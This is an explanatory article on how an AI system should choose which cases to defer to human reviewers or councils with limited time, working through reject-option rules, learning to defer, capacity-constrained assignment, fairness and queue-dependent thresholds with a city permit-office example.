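# Deferring to people with limited capacity: how an AI should ration human and collective attention

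## Deferring decisions to people whose time is limited

An AI system defers when it passes a case to a person or to a collective body, such as a council or a panel of judges, instead of deciding it. Researchers usually illustrate deferral with fraud alerts, borderline social-media posts and medical scans. For the people who receive it, a deferred case is an escalation. They may know things the AI does not, or judge better, but their time is limited. Their capacity, the number of cases they can properly decide in a given period, is usually far smaller than the number an AI system can process.

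Suppose an imaginary city's AI system handles 1,000 permit applications a month for fences, shop signs, extensions and changes of use. The city's planning officers can review 50 of them properly, and the city council, which meets and votes, can take 3. If officers and council both fill their capacity with different cases, the AI decides the remaining 947. The share of cases the AI decides itself, here 94.7%, is called its coverage. Choosing which 5.3% to defer is the hard part. The early theory of deferral helps less with this than one might expect, because it was developed to answer a different question.

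### The reject option

In 1970, C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition gave the classic treatment of when a machine should decline to answer. Chow's classifier may abstain for a fixed penalty, and the aim is to minimize the expected total of error and abstention penalties. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates the solution as finding the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstaining if that loss exceeds the abstention penalty. With two possible answers and a loss of 1 for any error, the rule becomes a confidence threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses an abstention penalty of 0.2, so the classifier answers only when it gives one answer a probability above 0.8. At a confidence of 0.7, it abstains because the expected loss from answering is 0.3, which exceeds 0.2.

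Someone has to choose the figure of 0.2, which is awkward when errors and abstentions are measured in different units. There is no obvious way to convert a wrongly approved extension into hours of an officer's time. Franc and colleagues discuss two alternatives. A designer can set a tolerable error rate for the answered cases and maximise coverage, or set the coverage and minimise the error rate on the answered cases. They prove that both lead to a policy of the same form as Chow's, which answers when the expected loss is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and, if necessary, decides at random when it is exactly at the threshold. Current work, such as *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026), still uses these definitions of coverage and risk.

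Chow's rule does not account for what happens to a case after the model abstains, so the penalty for abstaining is the same whether the case goes to a specialist or a novice.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. One of their examples is a model that detects melanoma but is bad at recognising the non-pigmented form. If the model defers whenever its confidence is low, it passes these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain guess. They therefore replaced the constant penalty for abstaining with the loss of whoever takes over the case, and showed that the reject option is the special case in which that person's loss is always the same.

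Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the loss in a form on which much later work builds. Let h(x) be the AI's answer on case x, m the human's answer and y the correct one. Let r(x) be 1 if the AI defers and 0 if it keeps the case. The expected loss is then

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The term on the left counts the AI's errors on the cases it keeps, and the term on the right counts the human's errors on the cases it passes on. The loss is lowest if the AI defers exactly when the human is at least as likely as the AI to be right. The difference between these two probabilities, weighted by the stakes where stakes differ, is the deferral gain.

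Four permit applications with invented probabilities show how far this differs from a confidence threshold. The example uses Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.2.

| Application | AI right | Officer right | Deferral gain | Reject option | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden fence | 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.02 | keep | keep |
| Shop sign | 0.85 | 0.95 | +0.10 | keep | defer |
| Extension beside a railway | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | defer | keep |
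| New use for a historic building | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 | defer | defer |

The two rules give different results for the shop sign, where the AI is fairly confident but the officer's judgment is better, and for the railway extension, where the AI is unsure but the officer's judgment is worse.

Mozannar and Sontag's main technical contribution was a way to train such a system. The loss above is hard to minimise directly, so they devised an easier substitute whose minimum provably gives the same decisions. They tested it on CIFAR10H, a set of small photographs labelled by crowdworkers. A simulated reviewer, whose answers were drawn from those labels, was right 95.22% of the time. The AI and reviewer together were right 96.29% of the time, against 95.09% for a method that trains the AI separately and then compares its confidence with an estimate of the reviewer's.

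In the same experiment, the more accurate system kept only 51.67% of the images, while the confidence method kept 79.48%. It therefore deferred more than twice as often for a gain of about one percentage point in accuracy. At that rate, the permit office would have some 483 escalations a month for 53 places. The experiment's loss penalized the human's mistakes on deferred images, but not the use of the human's time.

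### When the reviewer is better at everything

The rule fails when the officers are better than the AI on every type of application. Suppose they are right 95% of the time and the AI 90%. Each month, the AI would make 100 expected errors if it decided all 1,000 applications, and the officers would make 50, so an AI following the rule defers all 1,000 to people who can review only 50. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, raise this objection to earlier methods for teams of experts. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, confirm that giving everything to the dominant expert is optimal when capacity is unlimited. Better training therefore won't fix the problem, because the rule is already optimal for a loss that leaves out the limit on officers'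 time. It compares two probabilities one case at a time and ignores that an officer busy with a fence is unavailable for the historic building.

In practice, the 950 surplus cases wait, or the officers rush them, or they fall back to the AI. If the officers had the same five-point advantage on every case, 50 careful reviews would prevent 2.5 errors a month, whichever 50 they took. But their advantage varies from case to case, so it matters a good deal which ones they review. Leitão (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, points out that giving each case in turn to the best person available uses up that person's time on whatever arrives early. Someone who is better than the rest of the team at everything should get the cases the others are most likely to get wrong. Doing this systematically requires a shadow price, λ, and the AI defers a case only if the gain from deferring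 it exceeds λ.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI should specialise in the cases it will keep, since deferred cases can fall back to it. Mozannar and Sontag train the AI and the deferral rule together to allow this specialisation. In their example, a simple model cannot do well on two groups of cases at once, so it does best by leaving one group to the expert. Leitão, Alves and colleagues see specialisation as a weakness because the AI ends up poor at the cases it expects to defer, and those cases return to it whenever reviewers are unavailable. The better approach depends on whether a reviewer is always available. A permit office with 50 places for review always has overflow, which favours an AI trained to cope with every type of application.

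Overloading the best reviewer also causes harm. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, report that a naive version of their training method sends most queries to one or a few high performers while the others sit idle. As an example of the danger, they cite a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, against an average of 50. A single malpractice case is weak evidence about error rates, but it illustrates the workload that sending everything to the best person can create. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, observe that deferral algorithms still tend to favour whichever expert is best on most cases and overlook specialists, so the results can be barely better than always using that one expert.

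### Three meanings of "budget"

Much of the research on these problems refers to budgets, costs or constraints. These terms can mean any of three things: a charge for each query, a cap on the number of reviews while the system is in use, or a limit on the number of expert answers that developers collect for training.

A penalty per query is the oldest device for limiting deferrals and the easiest to add. Mozannar and Sontag note that a designer can add a consultation penalty to the human's error. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) does this with a penalty of 0.1 in some experiments and 0.05 in another, before rescaling. At a penalty of 0.1, the AI defers only if the reviewer's chance of being right is more than ten percentage points higher than its own. The penalty sets how much better the reviewer must be but doesn't limit how many cases pass that test, so a penalty that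 produces 50 escalations in March could produce 120 in April if the city has just rewritten its zoning code.

Wu and colleagues distinguish a cap on reviews, which limits how many tasks each expert gets, from a spending limit, under which a cheap and accurate expert could take every task. Their caps are long-run shares, such as 90% of tasks for a model and 10% for a human, which the system has to meet on average. A reviewer who averages 50 cases a month could therefore still get 80 in a bad month. Alves and colleagues let the operator set each person's limit while the system is running, because people work shifts and take days off. In tests on fraud alerts, their method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, but the nine analysts were simulated. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers cases that have to wait for an expert, where the loss from deferring one more depends on the state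 of the queue.

The proof by Franc and colleagues implies that a target for coverage, the share of cases the AI keeps, and a suitably chosen penalty for each deferral lead to the same kind of threshold, provided the distribution of cases is known. The right penalty can be hard to find in training. Nguyen and colleagues tried to hold a system to a coverage of 0.2 by penalising departures from that target. With a penalty weight of 1 the AI kept no cases, with a weight of 50 it kept all of them, and a search between the two values did not converge. They had similar trouble when they varied the penalty for deferring to each expert. This evidence comes from one way of training on particular data, and it does not contradict the proof. Still, an office with 50 places has good reason to impose that limit directly rather than rely on a deferral penalty to produce it.

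Limits on experts' time matter even before the system makes any decisions, because standard training requires every expert to label every training example. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) reports that this takes 8,000 labels per expert on one set of skin images and 50,000 on CIFAR10H, while its own method needs 840 and 1,500. In that method, the AI lists the answers it rates as plausible. If there is only one, the AI decides the case itself. Otherwise, the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual training but queries experts less often. For each example, its algorithm picks one expert at random and is more likely to query that expert when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree most. It matched the accuracy of full training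 with under 40% of the queries.

A city could use fewer labels in this way and still overwhelm its officers in the first month of use, because the savings apply only to training. But labelling and reviewing both take up the officers' working hours. If they can review 50 cases a month, providing 840 labels would take their entire capacity for nearly 17 months, and providing 8,000 would take it for more than 13 years.

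### Why a council differs from a pool of reviewers

In all these methods, the human side is one person, or several people who can divide the cases among themselves. A council works by a collective procedure, a set of rules under which its members decide together, so each item takes up everyone's time at once. If nine councillors spend 40 minutes on a disputed permit, it takes six hours of human attention, and none of them can deal with another item meanwhile. If each officer reviews ten applications a month, adding two officers raises the limit from 50 to 70, but adding two councillors leaves the council's limit at 3, or lowers it, since more people may want to speak. The council can handle more items by sitting longer, as far as its debating time allows, or by giving some to a committee, though fewer members decide in a committee.

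The council also makes too few decisions to learn much from. At three items a month, it makes 36 decisions a year, so gathering the 840 labels that even Bary and colleagues' leaner method needs would take more than 23 years, with several elections in between.

The loss function fits a council badly. It counts a human error whenever m differs from y, which assumes a correct answer independent of the human's. That is a fair approximation for an officer who checks drawings against a building code. But on many questions, such as whether a quiet street should have a nightclub, the council's vote settles the answer. If developers therefore use the vote as y, the council is by definition never wrong. It is then at least as good as the model on every case, so the standard rule would send it all 1,000 applications.

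## Choosing which cases people see when only a fixed number can be reviewed

If the city's officers can review only 50 of its 1,000 monthly applications, it no longer matters much whether an officer would do better than the AI on a given case. What matters is whether that case would benefit more from review than the cases it would displace. Let μ_AI(x) be the AI's chance of being right on case x and μ_H(x) the officer's. The expected number of correct decisions is then

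Σ μ_AI(x) over all cases + Σ [μ_H(x) − μ_AI(x)] over the deferred cases

The first sum is what the AI would achieve alone, so it doesn't depend on which cases go to the officers. The second is the sum of the deferral gains, and it is largest when the officers get the 50 cases with the largest gains. If they had a case with a smaller gain than one the AI kept, swapping the two would raise the total without taking more of anyone's time.

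Suppose there are five applications and room to review two. The figures are invented.

| Application | AI right | Officer right | Deferral gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home business | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Roof terrace | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Garage | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Café awning | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Fuel store | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

If the AI decides all five cases alone, it gets 3.60 right on average. Deferring the two cases it is least confident about, the home business and the café awning, adds 0.25 to that average. Choosing two cases at random would add 0.248, so here the confidence rule is hardly better than chance. Deferring the roof terrace and the café awning, where the officer improves most on the AI, adds 0.45. The confidence rule does badly because it picks the home business, which the officer finds almost as hard as the AI does.

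The confidence rule does worse here only because the officer's accuracy varies between applications. If the officer were equally accurate on every application, the AI's least confident cases would also have the largest gains, and both rules would pick the same two.

So far every mistake has counted the same. If a mistake about the fuel store does 15 times as much harm as one about an awning, the gain from reviewing it becomes 15 × 0.02 = 0.30, the largest of the five. Officers then review the fuel store and the roof terrace, and the café awning goes back to the AI. Any weight above 10 would have the same effect, because 10 × 0.02 equals the awning's 0.20. Since a small change in a weight can change which cases officers review, the choice of weights deserves as much scrutiny as the AI's accuracy.

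### The price of a place

With equal stakes, any shadow price λ from 0.10 to just under 0.20 selects the roof terrace and the café awning for review. A third place would go to the garage and increase the total benefit by 0.10, while losing one of the two existing places would reduce it by 0.20. A manager can use these numbers to judge whether an hour of overtime is worth paying for.

Wu and colleagues prove that the same idea works for any number of decision-makers, human or machine. Each agent a has an expected accuracy μ_a(x) on case x and a fixed share α_a of all cases. The assignment policy sends case x to agent a with probability P(a|x), and the problem is to

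maximise E[ Σ_a P(a|x) μ_a(x) ] subject to E[ P(a|x) ] = α_a for every agent

The constraints link every case to every other, since a place given to one is lost to the rest. The standard way to undo this link is to charge λ_a for each case that goes to agent a and to refund the charge on the agent's allotted share:

E[ Σ_a P(a|x) (μ_a(x) − λ_a) ] + Σ_a λ_a α_a

The refund is the same however the policy distributes the cases, so the policy only has to maximise the first part. It can do this one case at a time, by giving each case to the agent with the highest μ_a(x) − λ_a. The right values of λ_a are those at which every agent receives exactly its share. With one AI and one reviewer, the policy defers when the gain exceeds the reviewer's λ_a minus the AI's. If the AI can take any number of cases, its λ_a is zero, and the reviewer's is the λ of the five-case example.

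With several reviewers, the most accurate person often should not get the case, because their time is worth more on other cases. Suppose that on a barn conversion the AI is right with probability 0.70, an ordinary officer with probability 0.88 and a conservation specialist with probability 0.97. From each reviewer's probability, we subtract the value of their time on other cases. If that value is 0.12 for the officer and 0.25 for the specialist, the adjusted scores are 0.70 for the AI, 0.76 for the officer and 0.72 for the specialist, so the officer gets the case. In a quiet month, when the value of the specialist's time elsewhere falls to 0.15, the specialist's score rises to 0.82 and the specialist gets the case instead.

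Wu and colleagues treat each agent's share as a quota that it must fill, which would sometimes do harm in a permit office. If the officers beat the AI on only 30 applications in some month, a quota of 50 would send them 20 more on which they are no better and may be worse. Treating the 50 places as a ceiling avoids this, because the penalty for sending a case to the officers then can't fall below zero, and the spare places stay empty. In an extra experiment closer to the permit office's position, the researchers added an agent with no limit to two agents with quotas, and the combination had lower error rates than the unlimited agent alone.

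### How much ranking helped in tests

An office doesn't know the accuracies or the prices in advance, but the algorithm that Wu and colleagues tested estimates both as it works. After each task it learns only whether the agent it chose was right, and it raises an agent's price whenever that agent has had more than its share of tasks. In a simulation where the researchers could calculate the correct price difference, 0.481, the algorithm's estimate averaged 0.471 over the last 500 of 5,000 tasks.

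They then compared the algorithm with random assignment at the same shares on eight datasets. One comparison used two models that look for tumours in tissue images, each trained on images from a different hospital. Each model was right on 69% of images from a third hospital, so splitting those images evenly at random would give a 31% error rate. Keeping the even split but sending images to the model more likely to read them correctly cut the error rate to about 23%, without any change to the models.

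Results elsewhere varied with the method and the shares. Error rates fell by 4.80 to 10.70 percentage points on a task about bank customers, but by only 0.60 to 1.80 points on one about shopping coupons. The only test with a real person paired one annotator with an image classifier on noisy photographs, and errors fell by 1.26 to 4.21 points. That test used only 200 photographs, each repeated ten times, so it is limited evidence of how an office would fare.

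The ranking helps more when the agents' performance differs more from case to case. Wu and colleagues built 25 versions of the bank task by changing which information each of two models could use. The algorithm beat random assignment every time, but the average improvement ranged from under one point to over four. The improvement correlated strongly (0.80 to 0.87) with the share of cases on which the two models' accuracy differed. An office can therefore find out with little effort whether ranking is worthwhile by checking in past files whether its officers' advantage over the AI varies much between types of application.

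These tests use only random assignment as a baseline, which offices generally avoid when they can. The obvious simpler alternative is to defer the cases the AI is least confident about, and the experiments don't show how much of the improvement that rule would have produced.

Ranking also requires having several cases available at once. Nguyen and colleagues object to the common practice of scoring a whole test set and then choosing a cutoff, since a working system has to decide before it has seen all the cases. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues assigned tasks in batches of 100 and found a modest but consistent improvement over assigning each on arrival. Very large batches did worse because the algorithm received feedback on its earlier choices too late. Batching also adds delay. If a permit office used month-long batches, someone applying to build a fence could wait up to a month to learn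 who will decide.

### Assigning cases across a team

Alves and colleagues developed an earlier method, DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints), for teams whose members differ in skill and availability. A classifier estimates the probability that each case is, for example, fraudulent. A second model estimates the probability that a given expert would judge a given case correctly. This one model covers the whole team and takes the expert's identity as an input, so it can learn from records in which only one person reviewed each case. A solver then assigns all the cases in a batch together.

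The solver works from a capacity matrix, a table of how many cases each expert can take in each batch. Within those limits, it looks for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions. (The printed formula has "arg min", which would find the lowest total, but the text makes clear that the aim is to maximise it.) Finding the best assignment can take a very long time, so the researchers set a time limit. On their machine, allowing more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

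A small example shows why it helps to assign cases together rather than one at a time. Ana and Ben can each take one more application. Ana has a 0.95 probability of being right on either a shop front or a listed barn, while Ben's is 0.90 on the shop front and 0.60 on the barn. If the shop front arrives first and goes to the best person available, Ana takes it and Ben gets the barn, for 1.55 expected correct decisions. If Ben takes the shop front and Ana takes the barn, the expected number is 1.85.

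Alves and colleagues account for stakes during training by weighting each past case by the cost of getting it wrong. They tested their method, DeCCaF, on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. Fraudulent applications made up 1.1% of the dataset. A separate model screened the applications and raised alerts, which went to nine simulated analysts and the classifier. The tests combined two alert rates with three cost ratios to make six scenarios. At the middle ratio, missing a fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as turning away an honest customer. Each scenario had 25 variations, with different training records and different limits on how many cases each analyst could review.

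The main alternative, a greedy method, sent each alert to the analyst with the highest estimated accuracy, or to the next best if that analyst had no capacity left. With the lower alert rate and the middle cost ratio, DeCCaF's errors cost 3.4 units per 100 alerts, compared with 3.63 for the greedy method, 4.0 for random assignment and 4.58 for the classifier alone. The average reduction of 8.4% mentioned earlier roughly matches the comparison with the greedy method. The published averages imply a reduction of about 13% compared with random assignment.

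DeCCaF was significantly better than its rivals in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, which combined the lower alert rate with the highest relative cost of missed fraud, it beat random assignment in only 56% of the variations and the greedy rival in 52%, margins too small to show which method was better. At that cost ratio, the models of the analysts did worse than chance at ranking decisions by how likely an analyst was to get them right.

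The researchers credit the result to modelling the whole team together. But DeCCaF differed from the greedy method in using a solver as well as a shared model of the team, and the two methods were about equally good at predicting when an analyst would be right. Some of the advantage may therefore come from assigning the batch jointly, as with Ana and Ben. This matters in practice because an office could add a solver to whatever estimates it already has.

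### Limits on each person's share

DeCCaF applies its capacity limits when it assigns cases. Nguyen and colleagues apply theirs during training, where the system learns to keep each expert's and the AI's share of cases between a lower and an upper bound. One reason is fairness to staff, since radiologists on the same salary could reasonably complain if the most accurate of them got the most work.

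In theory, giving experts equal shares of the cases can lower accuracy but not raise it, because it rules out some assignments. Nguyen and colleagues measured the loss with real annotators on tissue images. With two experts, who were right on 91% and 87% of images, and an AI deciding about half the cases, accuracy was 90.13% when the system could send more cases to the better expert and 89.69% when it aimed for equal shares. They then added a third expert, who was right 99% of the time. Without balancing, the system sent that expert 46% of all cases and accuracy was 97.42%, compared with 96.35% with balancing.

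The researchers put the benefit of favouring the best expert at less than one percentage point, though their figure for three experts is 1.07. Either way, the benefit is small enough to give up so that one person doesn't get nearly half the work. The recorded accuracies also leave out any effect of fatigue, which would reduce the benefit further.

On another dataset, with eight annotators of similar skill, giving each annotator an equal share of the cases raised accuracy. The annotators' performance had changed between the training images and the test images, so without equal shares the system sent more cases to a person who had only looked best during training. An office with only a few records for each officer may therefore lose no accuracy by dividing cases equally.

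### Cases unlike any the AI has seen

Suppose the city changes its zoning code and starts receiving applications for large household batteries. The AI has never seen one, but it may still give a probability of 0.92, and the application will be ranked like any other with that score. The AI can be unsure because a case is a close call, which more data would not help much to settle, or because it has seen too few similar examples. Researchers call the second kind epistemic uncertainty, and a single confidence score may not reveal it.

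Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system should change its deferral policy when this kind of uncertainty is high. They report that two methods that do this outperformed existing ones on fraud detection while respecting capacity limits. Pearson (2024) describes both methods in an earlier thesis of the same title. One of them lowers the AI's confidence on cases that are far from its training data. It also moves its estimate of each expert's accuracy on those cases towards that expert's historical average, because there is little other evidence to use.

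The other method first estimates how closely a new application resembles past frauds and past honest applications, and sets a cutoff for each group that most of its members would clear. An application that clears neither cutoff goes straight to the expert with the best average record who can still take cases. All other applications go through ordinary learning to defer. Because experts have limited time, the optimiser also adjusts how unfamiliar a case must be before it skips the comparison with the AI.

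If every unfamiliar case went to a person, a surge in such cases could fill every review slot, whether or not people handled them well. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) sends unfamiliar cases to people by default but lets designers adjust the boundary, because the algorithm may still do better on some of them, especially those only slightly outside its experience. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) proposes a more exact measure of gaps in the AI's knowledge. Its predictor abstains when its expected regret exceeds a set threshold. Regret is the gap between its performance and that of an ideal predictor with full knowledge of the data.

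That measure covers only the AI's side of the comparison. The officers may never have seen a household battery application either, and their average record on fences and shop signs is weak evidence of how they would handle one. Unfamiliarity is a good reason to distrust the AI's 0.92, but whether to use an officer's time depends on what the officer can do about it, such as telephoning the fire service.

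### When the estimates are wrong

Ranking by gain requires estimates of both the AI's and the officer's accuracy on every case, and the officer's is usually harder to obtain. If the AI overstates its accuracy by five points on every application, all the gains shrink by the same amount and, with equal stakes, the same 50 cases still rank highest. Errors can change the ranking when they vary between cases or when stakes magnify them. In the five-case example, the fuel store was selected for review with a gain of 0.02 and a weight of 15. If the officer's true accuracy is 0.96 instead of 0.97, the weighted gain falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and the café awning should have been selected instead. For comparison, the stated probabilities of the classifier in DeCCaF's tests differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points.

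Choosing the applications with the largest estimated gains also selects the largest overestimates. Suppose the officers' true advantage is five points on every application, and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of ten points. The 50 applications at the top of the list would then have an average estimated gain of about 26 points but an actual gain of five. The office would believe its ranking was working very well, and unless it compared the estimates with outcomes, it would not learn that a lottery would have done just as much good.

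*Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* addresses the risk that a poorly fitted deferral rule could undermine the whole system. Its method lets the rule give a set or range of answers when it is too uncertain for a plain "defer" or "keep". This helps an office see which cases the rule is unsure about, but someone still has to decide what to do with them when there is no review capacity left.

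Outcomes can also be hard to observe. Wu and colleagues assume that the system learns immediately whether each decision was right, and they list delayed outcomes as one of the complications in practice. If an officer refuses an extension, nobody finds out whether it would have blocked the neighbour's light.

Much of the evidence also comes from simulated reviewers. Alves and colleagues generated each analyst's answers by flipping the correct label with a probability that depended on the details of the case. They set the analysts' skill so that each did better, on average, than rejecting every flagged application. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud dataset for this kind of research, has 50 such analysts and 300 test scenarios. Simulation lets researchers test many teams cheaply and know exactly how good each member is. But a simulated analyst follows a stable formula of the kind a model can learn, while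 real officers talk to each other, change their minds after a court ruling and leave for other jobs.

### Days when capacity changes

The cutoff for human review changes with staffing, even when the applications stay the same. In the five-case example, a third review place would go to the garage, while cutting the number to one would leave the café awning without a review. Two applicants with identical plans can therefore be treated differently because an officer was ill one day. A city may accept this, but it should be ready to explain it to the applicant whose case was handled by the AI.

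Alves and colleagues point out that balancing work over a month is different from balancing it every day, so their capacity matrix has a row for each batch. But daily limits can reduce the total gain from review. Suppose Monday's applications have gains of 0.30 and 0.25, and Tuesday's have gains of 0.04 and 0.03. Reviewing one each day yields at most 0.34, while reviewing both of Monday's yields 0.55. If officers can safely shift some work between days, the office should let them.

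Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied how strictly their algorithm kept to the agents' shares. On the tumour images, lenient settings gave lower error rates because the algorithm could temporarily exceed an agent's share when the cases justified it. At a setting ten times stricter than their usual one, performance was close to that of random assignment because the algorithm was mostly balancing workloads. Their shares stay fixed throughout, as do the bounds Nguyen and colleagues set in training, whereas DeCCaF's limits can change with the rota.

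### The best officer's record

Assigning cases well can make an office's best people look worse. Alves and colleagues warn that a highly skilled expert may receive only the hardest cases, while others get easier ones and their scores rise. An officer who would be right on 95% of a random mix might score 82% when given only historic buildings and boundary disputes. If managers use such scores to decide pay or promotion, they penalize the officer for being skilled enough to get the hard cases.

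Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every expert some randomly chosen cases and judging them on those. The same cases provide fresh data for retraining the system. The resulting loss of correct decisions can be estimated from the shadow price, λ. Suppose the city's five officers each take one random case a month, λ is 0.12 and the average gain over all applications is 0.03. The random cases displace five reviews that would each have added at least 0.12 correct decisions, and they add about 0.03 each, for a net loss of around 0.45 correct decisions a month. That loss is small, but each officer gets only 12 random cases a year, far too few to tell a reviewer who is 95% accurate from one who is 90% accurate.

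### Applicants whose cases never rank high

Suppose most of the home-business applications come from one poorer district. The AI is right on 55% of them and the officers on 60%, so the gain from review is only 0.05 and these applications are never selected. The ranking is correct by its own standard, since the officers' time does more good elsewhere, but the district ends up with the least reliable decisions in the city and no human review. Adding review places would hardly help, because the officers are not much better than the AI at these cases. Training the officers or asking applicants for better information might help.

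The system's estimate of a low gain may also be wrong in a way it cannot detect. It learns how good officers are on an application type from the cases they review. If an early estimate is too low, officers stop seeing those cases, and no new evidence arrives to correct it. The quotas in the experiments by Wu and colleagues ensured that every agent kept receiving work and feedback, but not that people would keep reviewing every kind of case. The screening stage in the fraud tests has a similar gap, since analysts never see an application that didn't raise an alert.

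Ranking by gain can also sort people by group without anyone intending it. In one of Wu and colleagues' datasets, two language models judged whether online comments were toxic, and which model was more accurate depended on the demographic groups the comments mentioned. Sending each comment to the better model cut errors by 4.07 to 6.65 percentage points, but comments about different groups then tended to go to different models. If one of the judges were human, some groups would get far more human attention than others.

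Leitão argues that assignment systems should optimise both fairness and performance within the limits of people's time. Human review doesn't guarantee fairness, because reviewers can be prejudiced too. *FiFAR* lets researchers control its simulated analysts' bias towards a protected attribute. Alves and colleagues left fairness incentives for future work.

A city could set a minimum number of reviews for each district. This adds another constraint to the optimisation, and the loss is again the difference between λ and the gains of the cases added to meet the minimum. The five random reviews a month would not be enough to check within a year whether the officers' advantage in a district is as small as the system estimates. A district that files 100 of the 1,000 applications would get about six random reviews a year, so the city would have to deliberately draw many more cases from it.

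## Deciding whether to defer as cases arrive and the queue grows

If the AI can't wait for a whole month's applications before ranking them, it can take a shortcut by estimating λ from past months and using it as a fixed threshold.

Suppose this threshold sends the officers 50 applications every month, which is what they can usually review. In August, holidays cut their capacity to 30, so 20 cases are left over. In September they can review 50 again, but another 50 cases arrive, so the backlog stays at 20 until capacity rises or fewer cases arrive. Spare time in July would not have helped, because officers can't review applications that nobody has filed yet. A threshold that is right on average therefore leaves review time unused in slack months and builds up a backlog in busy ones.

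Lykouris and Weng (2024) prove in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that a fixed threshold for sending cases to people can perform badly. Social media platforms commonly use such thresholds to choose posts for human review, and they have far more cases per reviewer than a permit office. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. In the proof, one post arrives per period, a reviewer finishes a post in half of the periods, and all posts look alike to the AI, so a fixed threshold sends either every post to review or none. If it sends none, the loss is twice that of an ideal system in which people review half the posts without delay. If it sends all of them, the queue grows until posts go out of date before anyone reads them, and over a long run the loss is at least a third higher than the ideal.

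### One budget for the whole year

One way to allow for busy and quiet periods is to give the AI a single total budget and let it choose when to use it. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach. The AI sees one case at a time and either decides it without using any budget or uses some to pass it to a person. The amount needed can differ from case to case, and the AI may have to learn it. The AI must therefore judge whether the person would do better and whether the improvement is worth that much of the remaining budget.

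Finding the best way to use the budget is computationally hard even for someone who knows every future case, so Reid and colleagues compare their algorithm with a fixed policy. This policy gives each kind of case a constant probability of deferral and has to meet the budget only on average. Earlier work by Agrawal and Devanur showed that no policy bound by the actual budget can do better in expectation, because the fixed policy is allowed to exceed the budget in unlucky runs.

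Like a long-run share, a total budget doesn't limit the reviews in any one month. If the AI used 200 of a year's 600 reviews in January, the officers would be busy with them until the end of April, even if it deferred nothing more. To avoid such a backlog, the AI has to take the queue into account.

### A threshold that rises with the backlog

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* puts the queue into the decision. Time runs in rounds, and at most one case arrives in each. The AI knows the backlog b, the number of cases already waiting for an expert. The cost of a round is

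c_hold · b + c_exp · (1 if the AI defers) + c_e · (1 if the AI keeps the case and gets it wrong)

The holding cost c_hold applies to each place in the queue that a waiting case occupies, c_exp is the cost of a review, and c_e is the cost of an error. After each round, the experts finish zero or more cases, and the rest stay in the queue.

If the AI has a probability p of being wrong, keeping the case costs c_e · p on average. Deferring it costs the review fee plus whatever one more case in the queue adds to future costs. This sum is the marginal cost of deferral, M(b), and the best policy is to defer when

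c_e · p > M(b)

The experts in this model are always right, so p is also the deferral gain, and M(b) divided by c_e is the shadow price λ. With a fixed monthly capacity, λ was constant all month, but here it changes from round to round. The researchers prove that it never falls as the backlog grows. When the queue is full, the AI has to keep the case, however unsure it is.

The last round is the easiest to work out, because there are no later decisions to consider. Let the holding cost be 1, the cost of an error 20 and the review fee zero, and let an expert finish a case with probability μ = 0.5 in each round. The expected cost of clearing a backlog of b cases after the last round is

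D(b) = c_hold · b(b + 1) / (2μ)

With these numbers, D(b) = b(b + 1), which gives 2, 6, 12 and 20 for clearing one, two, three and four cases. D rises faster than the backlog because each case also waits for the ones ahead of it.

Suppose three cases are waiting when the last one arrives, and there is an even chance that the expert finishes one more case before the final clearing begins. If the expert does, deferring raises the clearing cost from D(2) to D(3), an increase of 6. Otherwise, it raises the cost from D(3) to D(4), an increase of 8. The marginal cost is therefore 7, and the AI should defer if 20p is more than 7, which means a chance of error above 35%. With an empty queue, the increase is either 0 or 2, so the marginal cost is 1 and the AI should defer if the chance of error is above 5%.

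| Cases waiting | Marginal cost of deferral | Defer if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 | 15% |
| 2 | 5 | 25% |
| 3 | 7 | 35% |

An application on which the AI has a 30% chance of error would thus go to an expert if two cases were waiting, but not if three were.

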